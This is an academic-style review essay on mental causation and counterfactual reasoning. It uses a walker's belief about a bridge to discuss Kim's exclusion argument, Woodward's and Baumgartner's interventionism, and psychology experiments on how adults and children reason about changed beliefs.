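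Like high total cholesterol, the belief that the bridge is unsafe comes in different kinds with different effects. Some walkers who hold it think the wood has rotted, and 19% of them get lost. Others think a tree fell on the bridge, and 15% of them get lost. Neither figure includes a side effect, so the effect of believing that the bridge is unsafe lies between them, depending on how many walkers hold each belief. We can instead ask about each more specific belief, but we may then need to distinguish walkers who think one plank has rotted from those who think the whole bridge has, and walkers who are certain from those who only suspect it. A blood test can separate the main kinds of cholesterol, but there is no agreed list of the kinds of belief about a bridge.

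Air pressure also resembles belief in that it can't change on its own. Pearl points out that the pressure of a gas changes only if its temperature, volume or amount also changes. We still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the ride. Pearl reports that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has a similar worry about the temperature of a town, which could hardly have been different unless the wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns had been different too. Pearl answers by imagining that only the town's temperature changes while all of those stay as they are.

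So both minds and physical things have side effects and ambiguity, but the differences of degree are large. The law connecting pressure, temperature and volume is the same for every tyre, and a mechanic can measure each quantity with its own instrument. The connections between beliefs vary from person to person. When Ana hears that the bridge is rotten, she distrusts the map because she knows that the council printed it, but a tourist who has never heard of the council would go on trusting it.

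The best case for a difference in kind is that some beliefs can't be changed separately, but the same is true of some things outside the mind. We can imagine Ana believing that the bridge is rotten while keeping her opinion of the council, the map and her friend. It is much harder to imagine her believing it while expecting the planks to hold an elephant. No intervention, however precise, could change the first belief and leave the second alone. Similarly, nobody can raise a patient's LDL while holding her HDL, her other cholesterol and her total fixed. In both cases, it would be a mistake to treat one thing as a separate cause to be held constant while changing the other.

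## Separating the effects of a belief from those of its brain state

Ana's belief about the bridge can't change unless something in her brain does, just as a patient's total cholesterol can't change unless one of the kinds of cholesterol changes. Philosophers say that beliefs supervene on physical states, meaning that any difference in what people believe comes with some physical difference, although neither causes the other. A belief's realiser is the physical state that constitutes it on a particular occasion. When the stranger convinces Ana that the bridge is rotten, he changes her belief and her brain together, and no lie, however well designed, could change the belief without changing the brain. If persuaded walkers then get lost, that may be because of what they believe, or only because of the state of their brains.

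The puzzle would not arise if the belief were identical to the brain state, as identity theorists hold. But most philosophers think that different brain states can realise the same belief. Ana's friend can also believe that the bridge is rotten, though his brain differs from hers in many ways. Non-reductive physicalists conclude that beliefs depend on brain states without being identical to them.

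### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that, on this view, beliefs can't have physical effects. Raatikainen (2010), in *Causation, Exclusion, and the Special Sciences*, presents the problem as a set of plausible claims that seem incompatible. Applied to Ana, they give this argument:

1. Ana's belief that the bridge is rotten is not identical to any state of her brain.
2. Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Ana's turning onto the detour is a physical event, so some state of her brain and body was sufficient for it.
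3. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else at that time causes it too, unless the event is overdetermined, like the death of a man whom two members of a firing squad shoot through the heart.
4. People's actions are not regularly overdetermined in this way.
5. Therefore, Ana's belief does not cause her to take the detour.

Accepting the conclusion means treating beliefs as by-products of the brain that cause nothing. Rejecting the first premise leads back to the identity theory, and rejecting the second means physical causes sometimes aren't enough to move a body. Kim thought the only causal process here runs from one physical state to the next. In *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, Baumgartner quotes Kim calling the extra contribution of the higher-level state "totally mysterious".

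The argument may prove too much, since Raatikainen points out that it would apply to every science above fundamental physics, so an infection could not cause a fever. He adds that many philosophers of physics doubt whether the notion of a cause applies at the fundamental level, because the state of one small region may depend on the state of the entire universe. If they are right, and the argument rules out causes at higher levels, then there are no causes at any level.

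Kim also said he relied on a "perfectly intuitive" understanding of causation. But lay people in the three experiments reported in *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* were willing to count both a property and its various realisers as causes. They could be mistaken, but if so, Kim shouldn't appeal to intuition.

### Baumgartner against Woodward

Several philosophers hoped that Woodward's theory would rescue beliefs. According to that theory, the belief causes the detour if an intervention on the belief would change whether Ana takes it, and the stranger's lie looks like such an intervention. Baumgartner argues that it can't be one, because it breaks Woodward's own conditions:

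1. Ana's brain state is a cause of her taking the detour.
2. Her belief is neither identical to that brain state nor a step between it and the detour.
3. Anything that changes the belief also changes the brain state.
4. An intervention on the belief must be independent of every cause of the detour that works by another route.
5. So nothing could be an intervention on the belief with respect to the detour. Since Woodward requires that one could in principle intervene on a cause, the belief is not a cause.

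By this reasoning, the brain state confounds the experiment just as the stranger's shouting did, but speaking calmly won't remove it. Leaving the brain out of the model won't help either, because, as Baumgartner notes in a later paper, *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Woodward's conditions on interventions cover all causes of the outcome, whether or not the model includes them.

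This argument needs weaker premises than Kim's, because it doesn't assume that the brain state is sufficient for the detour or that overdetermination is rare. Woodward's theory can handle ordinary overdetermination. If two neurons both fire and either could set off a third, an experimenter can silence one and find that whether the third fires now depends on the other. But she can't remove Ana's brain state while keeping the belief.

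Woodward answers that an experimenter need not hold fixed what a variable consists in. In *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference*, Dijkstra and de Bruin (2016) explain this with Woodward's example of headaches. Alcohol makes a headache more likely, other liquids make it less likely, and the total amount somebody drinks is by definition the sum of the two. To test whether alcohol causes headaches, we could give people an extra glass of wine and the same amount of water as before. If we also had to keep the total the same, the experiment would be impossible, and we would have to conclude that alcohol doesn't cause headaches.

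Woodward therefore amends his conditions so that an intervention on a belief may also change the brain state that realises it. The intervention must be independent only of those other causes of the outcome that are not tied to the belief by supervenience or definition. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward, 2022), he still rejects the demand that the realiser stay the same. Under the amended conditions, the stranger's lie counts as an intervention on the belief, but his shouting still does not, because the nervousness it causes is not part of what the belief consists in.

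The headache example supports only part of this amendment. It shows that we shouldn't hold the total amount drunk fixed when we ask about one of its parts. But the belief corresponds to the total, because it depends on the state of the brain just as the total depends on the wine and the water. Once we know how much wine and water somebody has drunk, knowing the total gives us no further reason to expect a headache. Woodward needs another reason to think that a belief is more than a summary of what the brain is doing.

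In *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, Baetu rejects the amendment altogether. He says that if two things changed and either could explain the result, the experiment is inconclusive, even if we declare it legitimate to ignore one of them. He also denies that neuroscientists have shown that mental states supervene on brain states, since their experiments test only whether one thing causes another.

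Baetu thinks experimenters can avoid half the problem by comparing similar groups, as the stranger's coin toss allows, instead of holding variables fixed. But the warned walkers still end up with different beliefs and brains from the unwarned ones. Baetu attributes the remaining uncertainty to our ignorance of what words like "belief" and "pain" refer to, and recommends finding out more.

### What the amendment costs

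On one theory, only Ana's brain state causes her to go into the woods. On another, her belief is also a cause. Both theories predict the same result for every experiment, because her belief never changes unless her brain state does. Under the amended conditions, however, any change to her brain that gives her the belief counts as an intervention on the belief. Since she then goes into the woods, the belief automatically counts as a cause. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* recounts Baumgartner's objection that this makes mental causation a matter of stipulation.

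This is a problem for philosophers who hoped to refute Kim by experiment. Baumgartner describes a test, proposed by Lawrence Shapiro, in which an experimenter holds fixed the common causes of a mental state and an action, changes the mental state, and sees whether the action changes. A change in the action is supposed to be evidence that the mental state is a cause. But a belief that causes nothing would pass the test too, because the brain state that realises it would produce the action. The problem is the same whether the experimenter uses a lie, an instruction, a drug or an electrode to change the belief.

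Experiments can still detect beliefs that have no effect for other reasons. Suppose a rustle in the bushes makes Ana swerve off the path, and a second later she decides that the bridge looked rotten. If we had firmly convinced her beforehand that the bridge was sound, she would have swerved anyway. Her belief came too late to cause the swerve, and under Woodward's amended conditions it still doesn't count as a cause.

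Eronen replies to Baumgartner that many different brain states, involving many physical variables, can realise the same belief, and that whether these states have anything useful in common is an empirical question. The brain states that realise distrust of a bridge might have led to unrelated actions. If they reliably lead people to avoid the bridge, researchers have discovered something they couldn't have stipulated. He concedes that once we know all the causal patterns in the brain and how beliefs relate to them, no further experiment could confirm or refute mental causation.

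So Baumgartner is right that experiments can't answer one question, but its answer makes no difference to how many walkers get lost, or to what Ana would have done if the stranger had lied to her. Philosophers still argue about it. Gebharter (2024), in *Mental causation interventionism probabilistic supervenience*, develops what he considers the strongest argument that interventionism's core definitions exclude mental causes, while *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* argues that causal models can include such causes if they are built in a slightly unorthodox way.

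### Which difference matters

Suppose a turnstile opens for any £1 coin, and Ana puts in one from 2019. The turnstile opens because the coin is worth £1, and the date is irrelevant. According to a general principle called proportionality, a cause should be specific enough to make the difference to the effect, but no more specific.

Raatikainen applies similar reasoning to a man called John, who wants beer and believes there is some in the refrigerator. If his flatmate said he had drunk it all, John would go to the shop instead. So if John hadn't had the belief, he wouldn't have gone to the refrigerator. But if he hadn't been in exactly the brain state he was in, he might have been in a slightly different one that realised the same belief, and would still have gone. Raatikainen concludes that the belief caused John to go to the refrigerator and that this particular brain state did not.

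To see this in Ana's case, suppose that each of her possible beliefs about the bridge has two realisers:

| Brain state | What she believes | Where she goes | Which foot she starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | The bridge is rotten | Takes the detour | Left |
| R2 | The bridge is rotten | Takes the detour | Right |
| S1 | The bridge is sound | Crosses | Left |
| S2 | The bridge is sound | Crosses | Right |

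Ana is in R1. If something convinces her that the bridge is sound, she moves to S1 or S2 and crosses. If something only ends R1, her route depends on which state she enters next. Suppose that small disturbances are the most common, so that she moves to R2 70% of the time, to S1 20% and to S2 10%. In R2 she still takes the detour, so ending R1 changes her route only 30% of the time, whereas changing her belief always changes it. The foot she starts with depends on the physical detail rather than the belief, since a change from R1 to R2 switches her foot without changing her opinion of the bridge.

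Ana's brain state still makes a difference to her route if we compare R1 with S1, and Raatikainen accepts that brain states are causally relevant in this sense. We could also define a physical condition, "R1 or R2", that makes the same difference as the belief. This is easy with four states, but with millions of realisers, the only practical way to tell which brain states to include might be to ask which of them amount to distrusting the bridge.

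The result also depends on how the brain works. If any disturbance to R1 moved Ana straight to S1, ending the brain state would change her route as reliably as changing the belief. List and Menzies (2009), in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, therefore argue that whether a physical cause excludes a higher-level one is contingent, and that one version of the exclusion principle even supports higher-level causes. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, agrees that interventionism is the right answer to Kim, but thinks it is a mistake to rely on multiple realisers. The argument does give a belief no advantage over its brain state if the belief has only one possible realiser, but then there is also less reason to deny that the two are identical.

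Kim could reply that making a difference to an effect is not the same as producing it, and that the brain state is what actually moves Ana's legs. Raatikainen thinks this picture of causation is misguided and that the exclusion argument confuses causes with sufficient conditions. We needn't settle what "cause" means in general to answer a question about what Ana would have done. That question is about what depends on her belief, and her route depends on it.

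### Stimulating brains and instructing people

Some neuroscientists give people a task or an instruction that changes their mental state, and measure what happens in the brain. Others use magnetic pulses or implanted electrodes to change brain activity, and measure how people think or feel. Many think the task studies show only correlations and the stimulation studies show causes.

Dijkstra and de Bruin find that Baumgartner's argument supports this view. An instruction changes a person's mental state and its realiser together, and the realiser also affects later brain activity, so we can't attribute that activity to the mental state. Stimulation avoids the problem because the brain state is the intended target. The mental state also changes, but by Baumgartner's reasoning it isn't a rival cause. Under Woodward's amended conditions, however, instruction and stimulation studies can both establish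 causes.

The case for stimulation studies is less straightforward than this suggests, because Woodward's original definition of a direct cause also requires holding fixed all other variables in the model. If the model includes the brain state that realises the *resulting* mental state, holding that brain state fixed prevents the mental state from changing. We can avoid this by leaving that brain state out, since for Woodward something is a cause if it qualifies in at least one model. Interventions on beliefs, however, fail whatever the model leaves out.

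Researchers who use stimulation can miss real causes. Dijkstra and de Bruin cite work suggesting that different arrangements of brain activity can produce similar mental states. A pulse that moved Ana from R1 to R2 would change neither her belief nor her route, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that R1 had nothing to do with either. Repeating the study with other people and other kinds of disturbance would make this mistake less likely.

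The dispute also affects how psychiatrists can describe treatments. If Woodward is right, they can say that therapy changed a patient's thoughts and that her new thoughts changed her brain. If Baumgartner is right, they can still say that therapy changed both, but not that her thoughts changed her brain. Dijkstra and de Bruin expect Baumgartner's view to make brain stimulation more attractive to psychiatrists. But the view gives them no reason to expect better results from stimulation, since a randomized trial of therapy would have the same result whichever philosopher was right.

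Experiments on pain show how hard it can be to say what an instruction acts on. Baetu describes one from 1997 in which hypnotic suggestion changed how unpleasant people found painful heat, but not how intense it felt. Activity changed in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, but not in the regions that process touch. The researchers did not claim that the unpleasantness caused this activity. If the unpleasantness consists in this activity, even Woodward's amendment wouldn't allow that claim, because a mental state doesn't cause the brain state that realises it.

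In a later experiment, people watched live readings from a brain scanner and learned to raise or lower activity in part of the same region. Their pain changed with that activity. This did not happen in people who trained with readings from another region or another person. The researchers changed people's brain activity indirectly, by giving them information and asking them to try to control it.

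### Replacing Ana's atoms

If we can't change a belief without changing the brain, perhaps we should describe the whole supposition in physical terms. We would start with the exact state of the world at noon, replace some of the atoms in Ana's head with others, and use the laws of physics to work out what happens next. This counterfactual is well defined as long as the laws apply to the new arrangement, even though no natural process would make the switch.

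It is hard to know which atoms to replace. "If she had believed that the bridge was rotten" doesn't specify whether R1, R2 or some other arrangement realises the belief. It also doesn't specify whether she remembers seeing solid planks a moment earlier, which might make her stop and look again.

Running forward every arrangement in which somebody has the belief, and averaging the results, would again require us to choose between conditioning and intervening. If we copied the brains of people who distrust a sound bridge of their own accord, 74% would come from careless people. To find out how the belief would affect Ana, we have to choose arrangements that keep her judgement, her eyesight and her memory of the map as they are. We can't identify these arrangements from the laws of physics alone. We also need to know which features of a brain make up her judgement and which make up her opinion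 of the bridge.

Questions about physical things are vague in the same way. "If the air pressure had been lower" doesn't specify where any molecule would be. This rarely causes trouble, because physicists know how pressure depends on molecules, and nearly all the arrangements that give a particular pressure move a barometer's needle to the same place. Nobody has a comparable account of how beliefs depend on atoms. In the table, the choice between R1 and R2 affects which foot Ana starts with but not her route. We can only assume that such choices usually don't affect real people's routes either, because telling people things has fairly predictable results.

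### Causes without a known place in the brain

Eronen thinks that beliefs can be causes even if nobody ever identifies them with particular brain states. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, a way of predicting what people will do by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. For Dennett, people have beliefs if this method reliably predicts their behaviour. For example, if Jim wants coffee, we expect him to go to the kitchen when he believes there is some there, and to the cafeteria when he believes it has run out. Critics objected that such beliefs are only useful fictions and that only the brain causes behaviour.

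Eronen answers that Woodward's theory requires a reasonably clear idea of what changing a cause would involve, not knowledge of the cause's location or structure. Psychologists have such an idea for many beliefs. In a typical misinformation experiment, people watch a film of a pickpocket in a black hat, and the researchers later mention his red hat. Many then report that the hat was red. The researchers can change people's belief about the hat and observe the effect without knowing where in the brain that belief is.

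Eronen compares beliefs to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a fluctuation in air pressure near Iceland and the Azores that helps to explain variations in climate. It depends on the movements of molecules in a very complicated way, and nobody could find it by looking at them one by one. Climate scientists consider it real because several independent kinds of measurement detect it. Eronen thinks we should accept that beliefs are real on the same grounds, if independent methods and observers agree about who has which beliefs.

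This may make it too easy to have beliefs, since we can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it believes the room is cold. Eronen replies that we have no clear idea of how to intervene on a thermostat's "beliefs". That seems wrong, since holding a match near the sensor would turn off the heating, much as a lie sends Ana into the woods. He also doubts that many independent methods would detect a chess computer's beliefs, which is a better reply. A thermostat's supposed belief shows up in little besides the heating, whereas Ana's shows up in where she walks, what she tells her friend, and what she says to the council when she gets home.

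## How people judge changed beliefs and changed things

Holding a match near a thermostat and lying to Ana both set a state from outside, but people without training in causal models may not see them as similar. Psychologists have rarely compared the two directly. In most of their experiments on counterfactuals, participants reason about balls, hormones or machines. Separate experiments cover beliefs and desires, so we have to compare results from different tasks.

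### When a supposition needs explaining

"If the ball had not moved" leaves open why it would have stayed still. In *Causal Explanation and Fact Mutability in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann tested when people explain the supposed event by changing its causes. They adapt Gärdenfors's idea that an event needs more explaining the more surprising it is, given everything else one believes. On their account, someone who supposes a surprising event looks for a cause that would make it likely. If that cause is surprising too, she looks for a cause of the cause, and she stops when the remaining surprise is tolerable.

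In the first experiment, 58 students read about moving balls. Ball C moves 90% of the time when ball A moves and 10% of the time when ball B moves, and on this occasion all three moved. On a scale from 0 (definitely no) to 10 (definitely yes), some students rated whether A would have moved if C had not, and others rated whether B would have. Anyone who imagined a hand holding C in place should have answered 10 to either question. The average was 3.4 for A and 6.1 for B, so the students tended to suppose that C stayed still because A, its stronger cause, stayed still.

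In two other stories, A always moves C, but it moves B only 5% of the time in one story and 95% in the other. When students supposed that C had not moved, they doubted that B would have (about 4 in both stories), presumably because A must then have stayed still. When they supposed that B had not moved, they mostly thought that C still would have (an average of 8.4 for the 5% link and 7.0 for the 95% link). The theory predicts this difference, since it is hardly surprising when a 5% link fails, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The experiment is better evidence that people avoid breaking causal laws that have no exceptions than that they respond to degrees of surprise.

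A second experiment included a decision. The captain of an overloaded lifeboat decides to search for a missing child, the crew find her, and the boat sinks when she climbs aboard. The 36 students were fairly doubtful that the crew would have found the child if the boat had not sunk (4.5), but more inclined to think the captain would still have decided to search (6.2). The decision came earlier in the chain, and Dehghani and colleagues think the students stopped looking once they had found a good enough explanation, so the result may not mean that people change physical events more readily than decisions.

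Ana's belief that the bridge is rotten needs explaining in the same way. Gärdenfors measures the power of an explanation by how much it raises the probability of the thing explained. Only 6.8% of all walkers distrust the sound bridge, compared with 50% of careless walkers and 91% of those who read the expert forgery. By this measure the forgery is the better explanation, but the measure doesn't account for how likely each explanation was to begin with. If nobody has mentioned a forger, we think of carelessness. So when asked "what if she had believed that?", we tend to think "she would have to be silly", much as we tend to think of bad weather when asked "what if the barometer had read low?"

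People also prefer to change some facts rather than others, even when they are equally certain of both. In another experiment, 69 students imagined narrowly missing an A because they got the last two questions of a test wrong. They had changed their answer to question 99 but not to question 100, and getting either right would have earned the A. When they supposed they had got the A, they were more inclined to undo the change to question 99 than to imagine changing question 100. In a story about a lost tennis match, they changed their own backhand more readily than their opponent's excellent serve. Earlier research had found that people undo actions more easily than omissions, and exceptional events more easily than routine ones. If that applies to Ana, people may prefer to explain her strange belief by something unusual that happened on her walk rather than by a lasting fault, provided the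 story mentions something unusual.

### Finding a hormone absent and preventing it

Lucas and Kemp's *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning* gives a model that allows for both readings of a supposition. It starts from Pearl's procedure, which sets the supposed event from outside and keeps the actual background conditions. Lucas and Kemp also allow the event to be supposed as merely observed, and they let the background conditions change. Each condition keeps its actual value with probability *s*, which they call stability, and otherwise takes a new value at random, with the usual probabilities. The model is the same as Pearl's if *s* is 1 and the event is set, while if *s* is 0, what actually happened doesn't affect the answer.

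Their example is a smoke alarm that only bacon sets off. Somebody cooks bacon on 90% of days, and it sets off the alarm 90% of the time. Today there was bacon and the alarm went off. With *s* at 0.5, the probability that there would still have been bacon is 95% if somebody had disabled the alarm, and 49% if somebody had simply found it silent.

The same model can make Ana careless even if we know that she is careful. Suppose we know this, and also that she trusts the bridge, and we again set *s* at 0.5. In the imagined situation she is careless with probability 5%, half the usual 10%. If she is still careful, she misjudges the bridge with probability 1%, half the usual 2%. If somebody sets her belief, the probability that she is careless stays at 5%. But if we imagine finding that she distrusts the bridge, we have to compare two explanations:

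careless and wrong: 5% × 50% = 2.5%

careful and wrong: 95% × 1% = 0.95%

The probability that she is careless is then 2.5/3.45, or 72%. Someone who reasons like this still believes that the real Ana is careful, but imagines a careless Ana because that is the most likely explanation for the belief.

The figure is so high because we treated a lasting trait as no more stable than a passing slip. Lucas and Kemp let each background condition have its own stability. If Ana keeps her character with probability 0.9, and we leave the stability of her luck at 0.5, the probability that she is careless falls to 34%. So how silly a strange belief makes someone seem may depend on how stable we think people's characters are.

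Lucas and Kemp tested the model with stories about hormones in mice. In the first experiment, a mouse had two rare, unrelated hormones. Participants judged whether it would still have had the second if they had observed that the first was absent, or if a special diet had prevented the first. Converted into probabilities, their answers averaged 53% for the observation and 72% for the diet. Participants who answered the same questions without first learning that the mouse had both hormones gave 41% and 46%. People therefore kept some of what they knew about the actual mouse, but with much less confidence than Pearl's model implies. The model with partial stability predicts no difference between the observation and the diet here. Lucas and Kemp suggest that some participants suspected a hidden common cause of the two hormones.

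In the second experiment, a mouse had three hormones, A, B and C, where A causes B and B causes C. Participants were more likely to think the mouse would still have had A if a diet had prevented B than if they had observed that B was absent. This matches an earlier result by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado. In the observation condition, participants who knew this mouse had all three hormones gave about the same answers about A as participants who didn't know. Those who knew seem to have treated a counterfactual observation much like an ordinary discovery, which is like answering a question about Ana using the figures for an unknown walker.

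A stability of 0.53 fitted the answers best across all six experiments. The sample was rather selective, since Lucas and Kemp excluded 47 of the 111 people in the counterfactual group for failing at least one check question whose answer followed directly from the story.

Rehder, Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*. They taught 47 students a system of four hormones in which causes usually, but not always, produce their effects, then fitted several models to each student's 56 judgements. Lucas and Kemp's model fitted best for 40% of the students. A new model, in which people start from what actually happened and imagine a limited number of random changes, fitted best for another 29%. Overall, it fitted almost as well as Lucas and Kemp's model, and it also describes steps that a person might go through. A model that leaves out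 what actually happened fitted best for 21% of the students.

The median stability was only 0.26, and individual students ranged from nearly 0 to above 0.75. Predictions from Lucas and Kemp's model correlated about 0.95 with the students' average counterfactual judgements, but only about 0.64 with a typical individual's. The model also made a mistake about cases where students supposed that one cause of a hormone was absent. Students seemed to assume that the other cause was exactly as it had been in the actual mouse, whereas the model let it vary. In this respect, the students reasoned more as Pearl recommends.

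Rehder and colleagues asked only about observed changes, so their experiment doesn't test the distinction between finding and setting. But both sets of experiments suggest that people make something like the barometer mistake when no minds are involved. So if people also misread "what if she had believed that?", we can't conclude that beliefs cause the confusion.

### Firefighters, sweets and false beliefs

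In 1998, Riggs, Peterson, Robinson and Mitchell told young children about Peter, a firefighter who is ill in bed while Sally is out. Somebody phones to report a fire at the post office, and Peter goes to help. When asked where Peter would be if there had been no fire, most three- and four-year-olds said the post office. The researchers also asked where Sally thinks Peter is. This is a false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that somebody can believe something untrue. Children who got one question right tended to get the other right.

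Later studies found the same link after adjusting for age, language and other abilities. The link might mean that children use counterfactual reasoning to work out false beliefs. But both questions also require a child to ignore where Peter really is, so a child who can't do that will fail both.

To separate these possibilities, Rafetseder, O'Brien and colleagues (2021) designed a story with a different tempting mistake (*Extended difficulties with counterfactuals persist in reasoning with false beliefs*). A mother puts sweets on a high shelf that her tall son can reach but her small daughter can't. The boy takes them to his room, ducking as he goes, so that his mother thinks she has seen the girl. The researchers asked children where the sweets would be if the girl had come instead, and where the mother thinks they are. The correct answer to both questions is the high shelf, but many children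 said the girl's room, because they changed who came and forgot that she was too short to reach the sweets.

The participants were 60 children aged 7 to 14 and 20 adults. The youngest group, aged 7 and 8, correctly answered only 43% of the counterfactual questions and 20% of the belief questions, although children that age find standard false-belief tasks easy. Adults got 90% and 85% right. When the mother put the sweets where both children could reach them, nearly everybody answered correctly. Scores on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.56. In a simpler second experiment with 85 children aged 3 to 12, the correlation was 0.73, or 0.56 after adjusting for age.

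Rafetseder and colleagues conclude that the two tasks need similar reasoning. They favour a theory on which a child works out what somebody believes by supposing that events happened as that person thinks they did, and asking what would follow. The shared mistake supports this theory because an inability to ignore the facts doesn't explain it, since the sweets are really in neither the girl's room nor the shelf. But moving the sweets to the high shelf was a fat-handed intervention, because it made both questions harder. A child who loses track of the girl's height will get both wrong even if the child doesn't use one answer to find the other. A more direct test would be to teach children only about counterfactuals and then check whether they improve at false beliefs.

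If the theory is right, people can easily imagine someone with a different belief without imagining her as foolish. To predict what Ana would do if she thought the bridge was rotten, we can suppose that it *is* rotten and ask what it would be sensible for her to do. She would take the detour, and we don't have to assume that she is careless. But this works only for predicting what she would do and think, since what happens to her may also depend on things that go with a rotten bridge, such as missing signposts.

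### Minds and machines in children's counterfactuals

*The subject of children's counterfactual thoughts* (Beck, 2020) reviews research on whether children find counterfactuals about minds harder than counterfactuals about things. In one experiment, run by David Sobel, three- and four-year-olds could say how a character would have felt if an event that satisfied her desire had not happened, but had trouble with stories in which a character was surprised because he hadn't known something. Sobel argued that children can reason counterfactually only about things whose causes they understand, and they understand simple feelings before they understand knowledge.

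Beck compared a mental and a physical question about the same story. Tom builds a sandcastle and calls his father to see it. When his father opens the door, the dog gets out, takes Tom's spade and drops it in the pond, which makes Tom sad. Beck asked some children whether Tom would have been happy or sad if he had not called his father, and others whether the spade would have been in the sandpit or the pond. The two groups performed about equally, but not very well, with an average of about one correct answer out of two. This is the fairest comparison in the review, but the mental question was about a feeling, and the result might have been different for a question about what Tom believed.

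Children don't reliably find counterfactuals about machines easier than counterfactuals about people, either. In one experiment, three-year-olds could already say what would happen if a block that sets off a music box were a different sort of block. In another, two discs rolled down two runways towards a toy pig, and the one on the shorter runway arrived first and knocked it over. The pig would have fallen even without that disc, because the second was on its way, but four- and five-year-olds did no better than chance when asked whether it would.

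Beck concludes that subject matter is not the main source of difficulty and suspects that time matters more. Three- and four-year-olds who have just watched a toy car drive into one garage can easily say where it will end up if it goes the other way *next* time, but find it harder to say where it would be if it had gone the other way *this* time. Perhaps they have to think back to before the event and then forward again. Beck adds that researchers still lack studies with very closely matched subject matter.

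### Choosing which mental state to change

Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024) point out in *How to Change a Mind* that when an action requires both a belief and a desire, it is harder to cause than to prevent. To get a woman to go to the post office, you may need to make her believe it is open and also give her a reason to go, but changing either the belief or the desire is enough to stop her. Similarly, a gas grill needs both gas and a spark, so it stays unlit if either is missing.

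Participants watched cartoons about animals and snacks. For example, a monkey likes grapes but loves bananas, and the aim is either to bring it to a chair or to make it leave. To bring it there, one could put grapes on the chair, so that it believes grapes are there, and take the bananas out of a basket elsewhere, so that it wants grapes. To make it leave, one could remove the grapes or put bananas in the basket. In every story, one puppet recommended making both changes and another said that one change would be enough.

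| | Chose both to make the animal come | Chose both to make it leave |
|---|---|---|
| 80 adults | 89% | 53% |
| 42 children aged 8 to 10 | 94% | 63% |
| 42 children aged 5 to 7 | 78% | 74% |

Adults and older children distinguished the two aims, and younger children did not. The adults' 53% isn't necessarily a mistake, because doing both also makes the animal leave and may still work if one change fails. To find out whether the younger children had trouble only with choosing, Wu and colleagues asked another 42 younger children to predict what would happen. They expected a change to be better at stopping an animal than at attracting it, but they didn't expect two changes to attract it more reliably than one.

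When the aim was to make the monkey leave, 64% of adults preferred changing both its belief and its desire to changing only its belief, and 42% preferred changing both to changing only its desire. The children showed the same preference. Perhaps this is because a monkey whose grapes have disappeared might stay where it is, whereas bananas in the basket give it somewhere to go.

The experiment fits the idea that people apply the same causal reasoning to minds as to grills. But it changed beliefs by moving the snacks, so every belief was true. Participants could have chosen correctly just by working out where the best snack would be, without thinking about beliefs. A better test would let participants lie to the monkey, for example by saying there are grapes on an empty chair. Working out where the best snack is would then give the wrong answer.

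### What others can bring themselves to believe

Moving snacks changes a belief by changing the evidence for it. In *Reason-Based Constraint in Theory of Mind*, Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues (2021) tested whether people think someone can adopt a belief without such a change. They gave stories to 939 adults. In one, Jeremiah is at sea and hears on the radio that a storm is coming, from a weather station that is either extremely reliable or extremely unreliable. Participants rated, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy), how easy it would be for him to come to believe that he will *not* meet a storm, either by thinking about it or by taking a pill that makes him forget how reliable the station is.

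Going by the reported averages, participants rated believing this by thinking at about 4.3 when the evidence for a storm was weak and 3.6 when it was strong. With the pill, the strength of the evidence made no clear difference (3.8 and 3.9). So participants thought strong evidence would hinder Jeremiah only while he was aware of it. They treated desires similarly, and thought he would find it harder to reason himself into wanting a storm if his ship was in bad repair.

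Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues, in *Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning*, develop this into a general account and report support for it from six experiments. On their account, people think of reasoning as a process that we can start but can't overrule, and that produces whatever beliefs and desires are supported by the reasons we are aware of. People therefore expect someone who wants to hold an irrational belief to avoid thinking about it or to put some of the evidence out of mind. Others have argued instead that people see minds as free to adopt any attitude, or that they confuse what someone can do with what she should do.

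This helps to explain why people are inclined to say "she would have to be silly". If Ana can see solid planks and is thinking properly, people will expect her to conclude that the bridge is sound. For her to believe otherwise, either her evidence or her thinking must be different. The question mentions no new evidence, so people imagine that her thinking is different. A forged report removes this inclination because Ana could then reach a different belief through the same good reasoning.

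The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Participants judged how easily Jeremiah could change his own mind, not what sort of person he would be if he had already changed it. The effect was also modest, a difference of about 0.7 points near the middle of a seven-point scale. It shows that participants on average thought strong evidence makes a contrary belief somewhat harder to adopt, but not that they thought it impossible.

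A barometer's needle doesn't drop by itself on a fine day either, but we can explain a low reading with anything that could move the needle. To explain Ana's belief without blaming her judgement, we have to find something that would have seemed to her like a good reason.

### Blaming people who were manipulated

How someone came to be in a state of mind also affects how much people blame her for what she does. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017), Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo first confirmed that people hold an agent less responsible when somebody else has manipulated her into acting. They then ran six more experiments to find which feature of manipulation produces this effect. Judgments of responsibility fell most when the manipulation bypassed the agent's own mental states. They explain this through counterfactuals, since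 a manipulator's plans can affect whether the outcome still depends on the person he manipulates.

After an ordinary lie, the outcome still depends on Ana, because she would have crossed the bridge if she had been more suspicious of the stranger. Suppose she leads a friend along the detour and he gets hurt. The experiments suggest that people would hold her more responsible than if a device had taken control of her legs. They would probably partly excuse her because she didn't know the bridge was sound, as they would anyone who makes an honest mistake. Surgery on her belief falls somewhere between the lie and the device, because it bypasses only part of her reasoning.

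### Simulating balls and people

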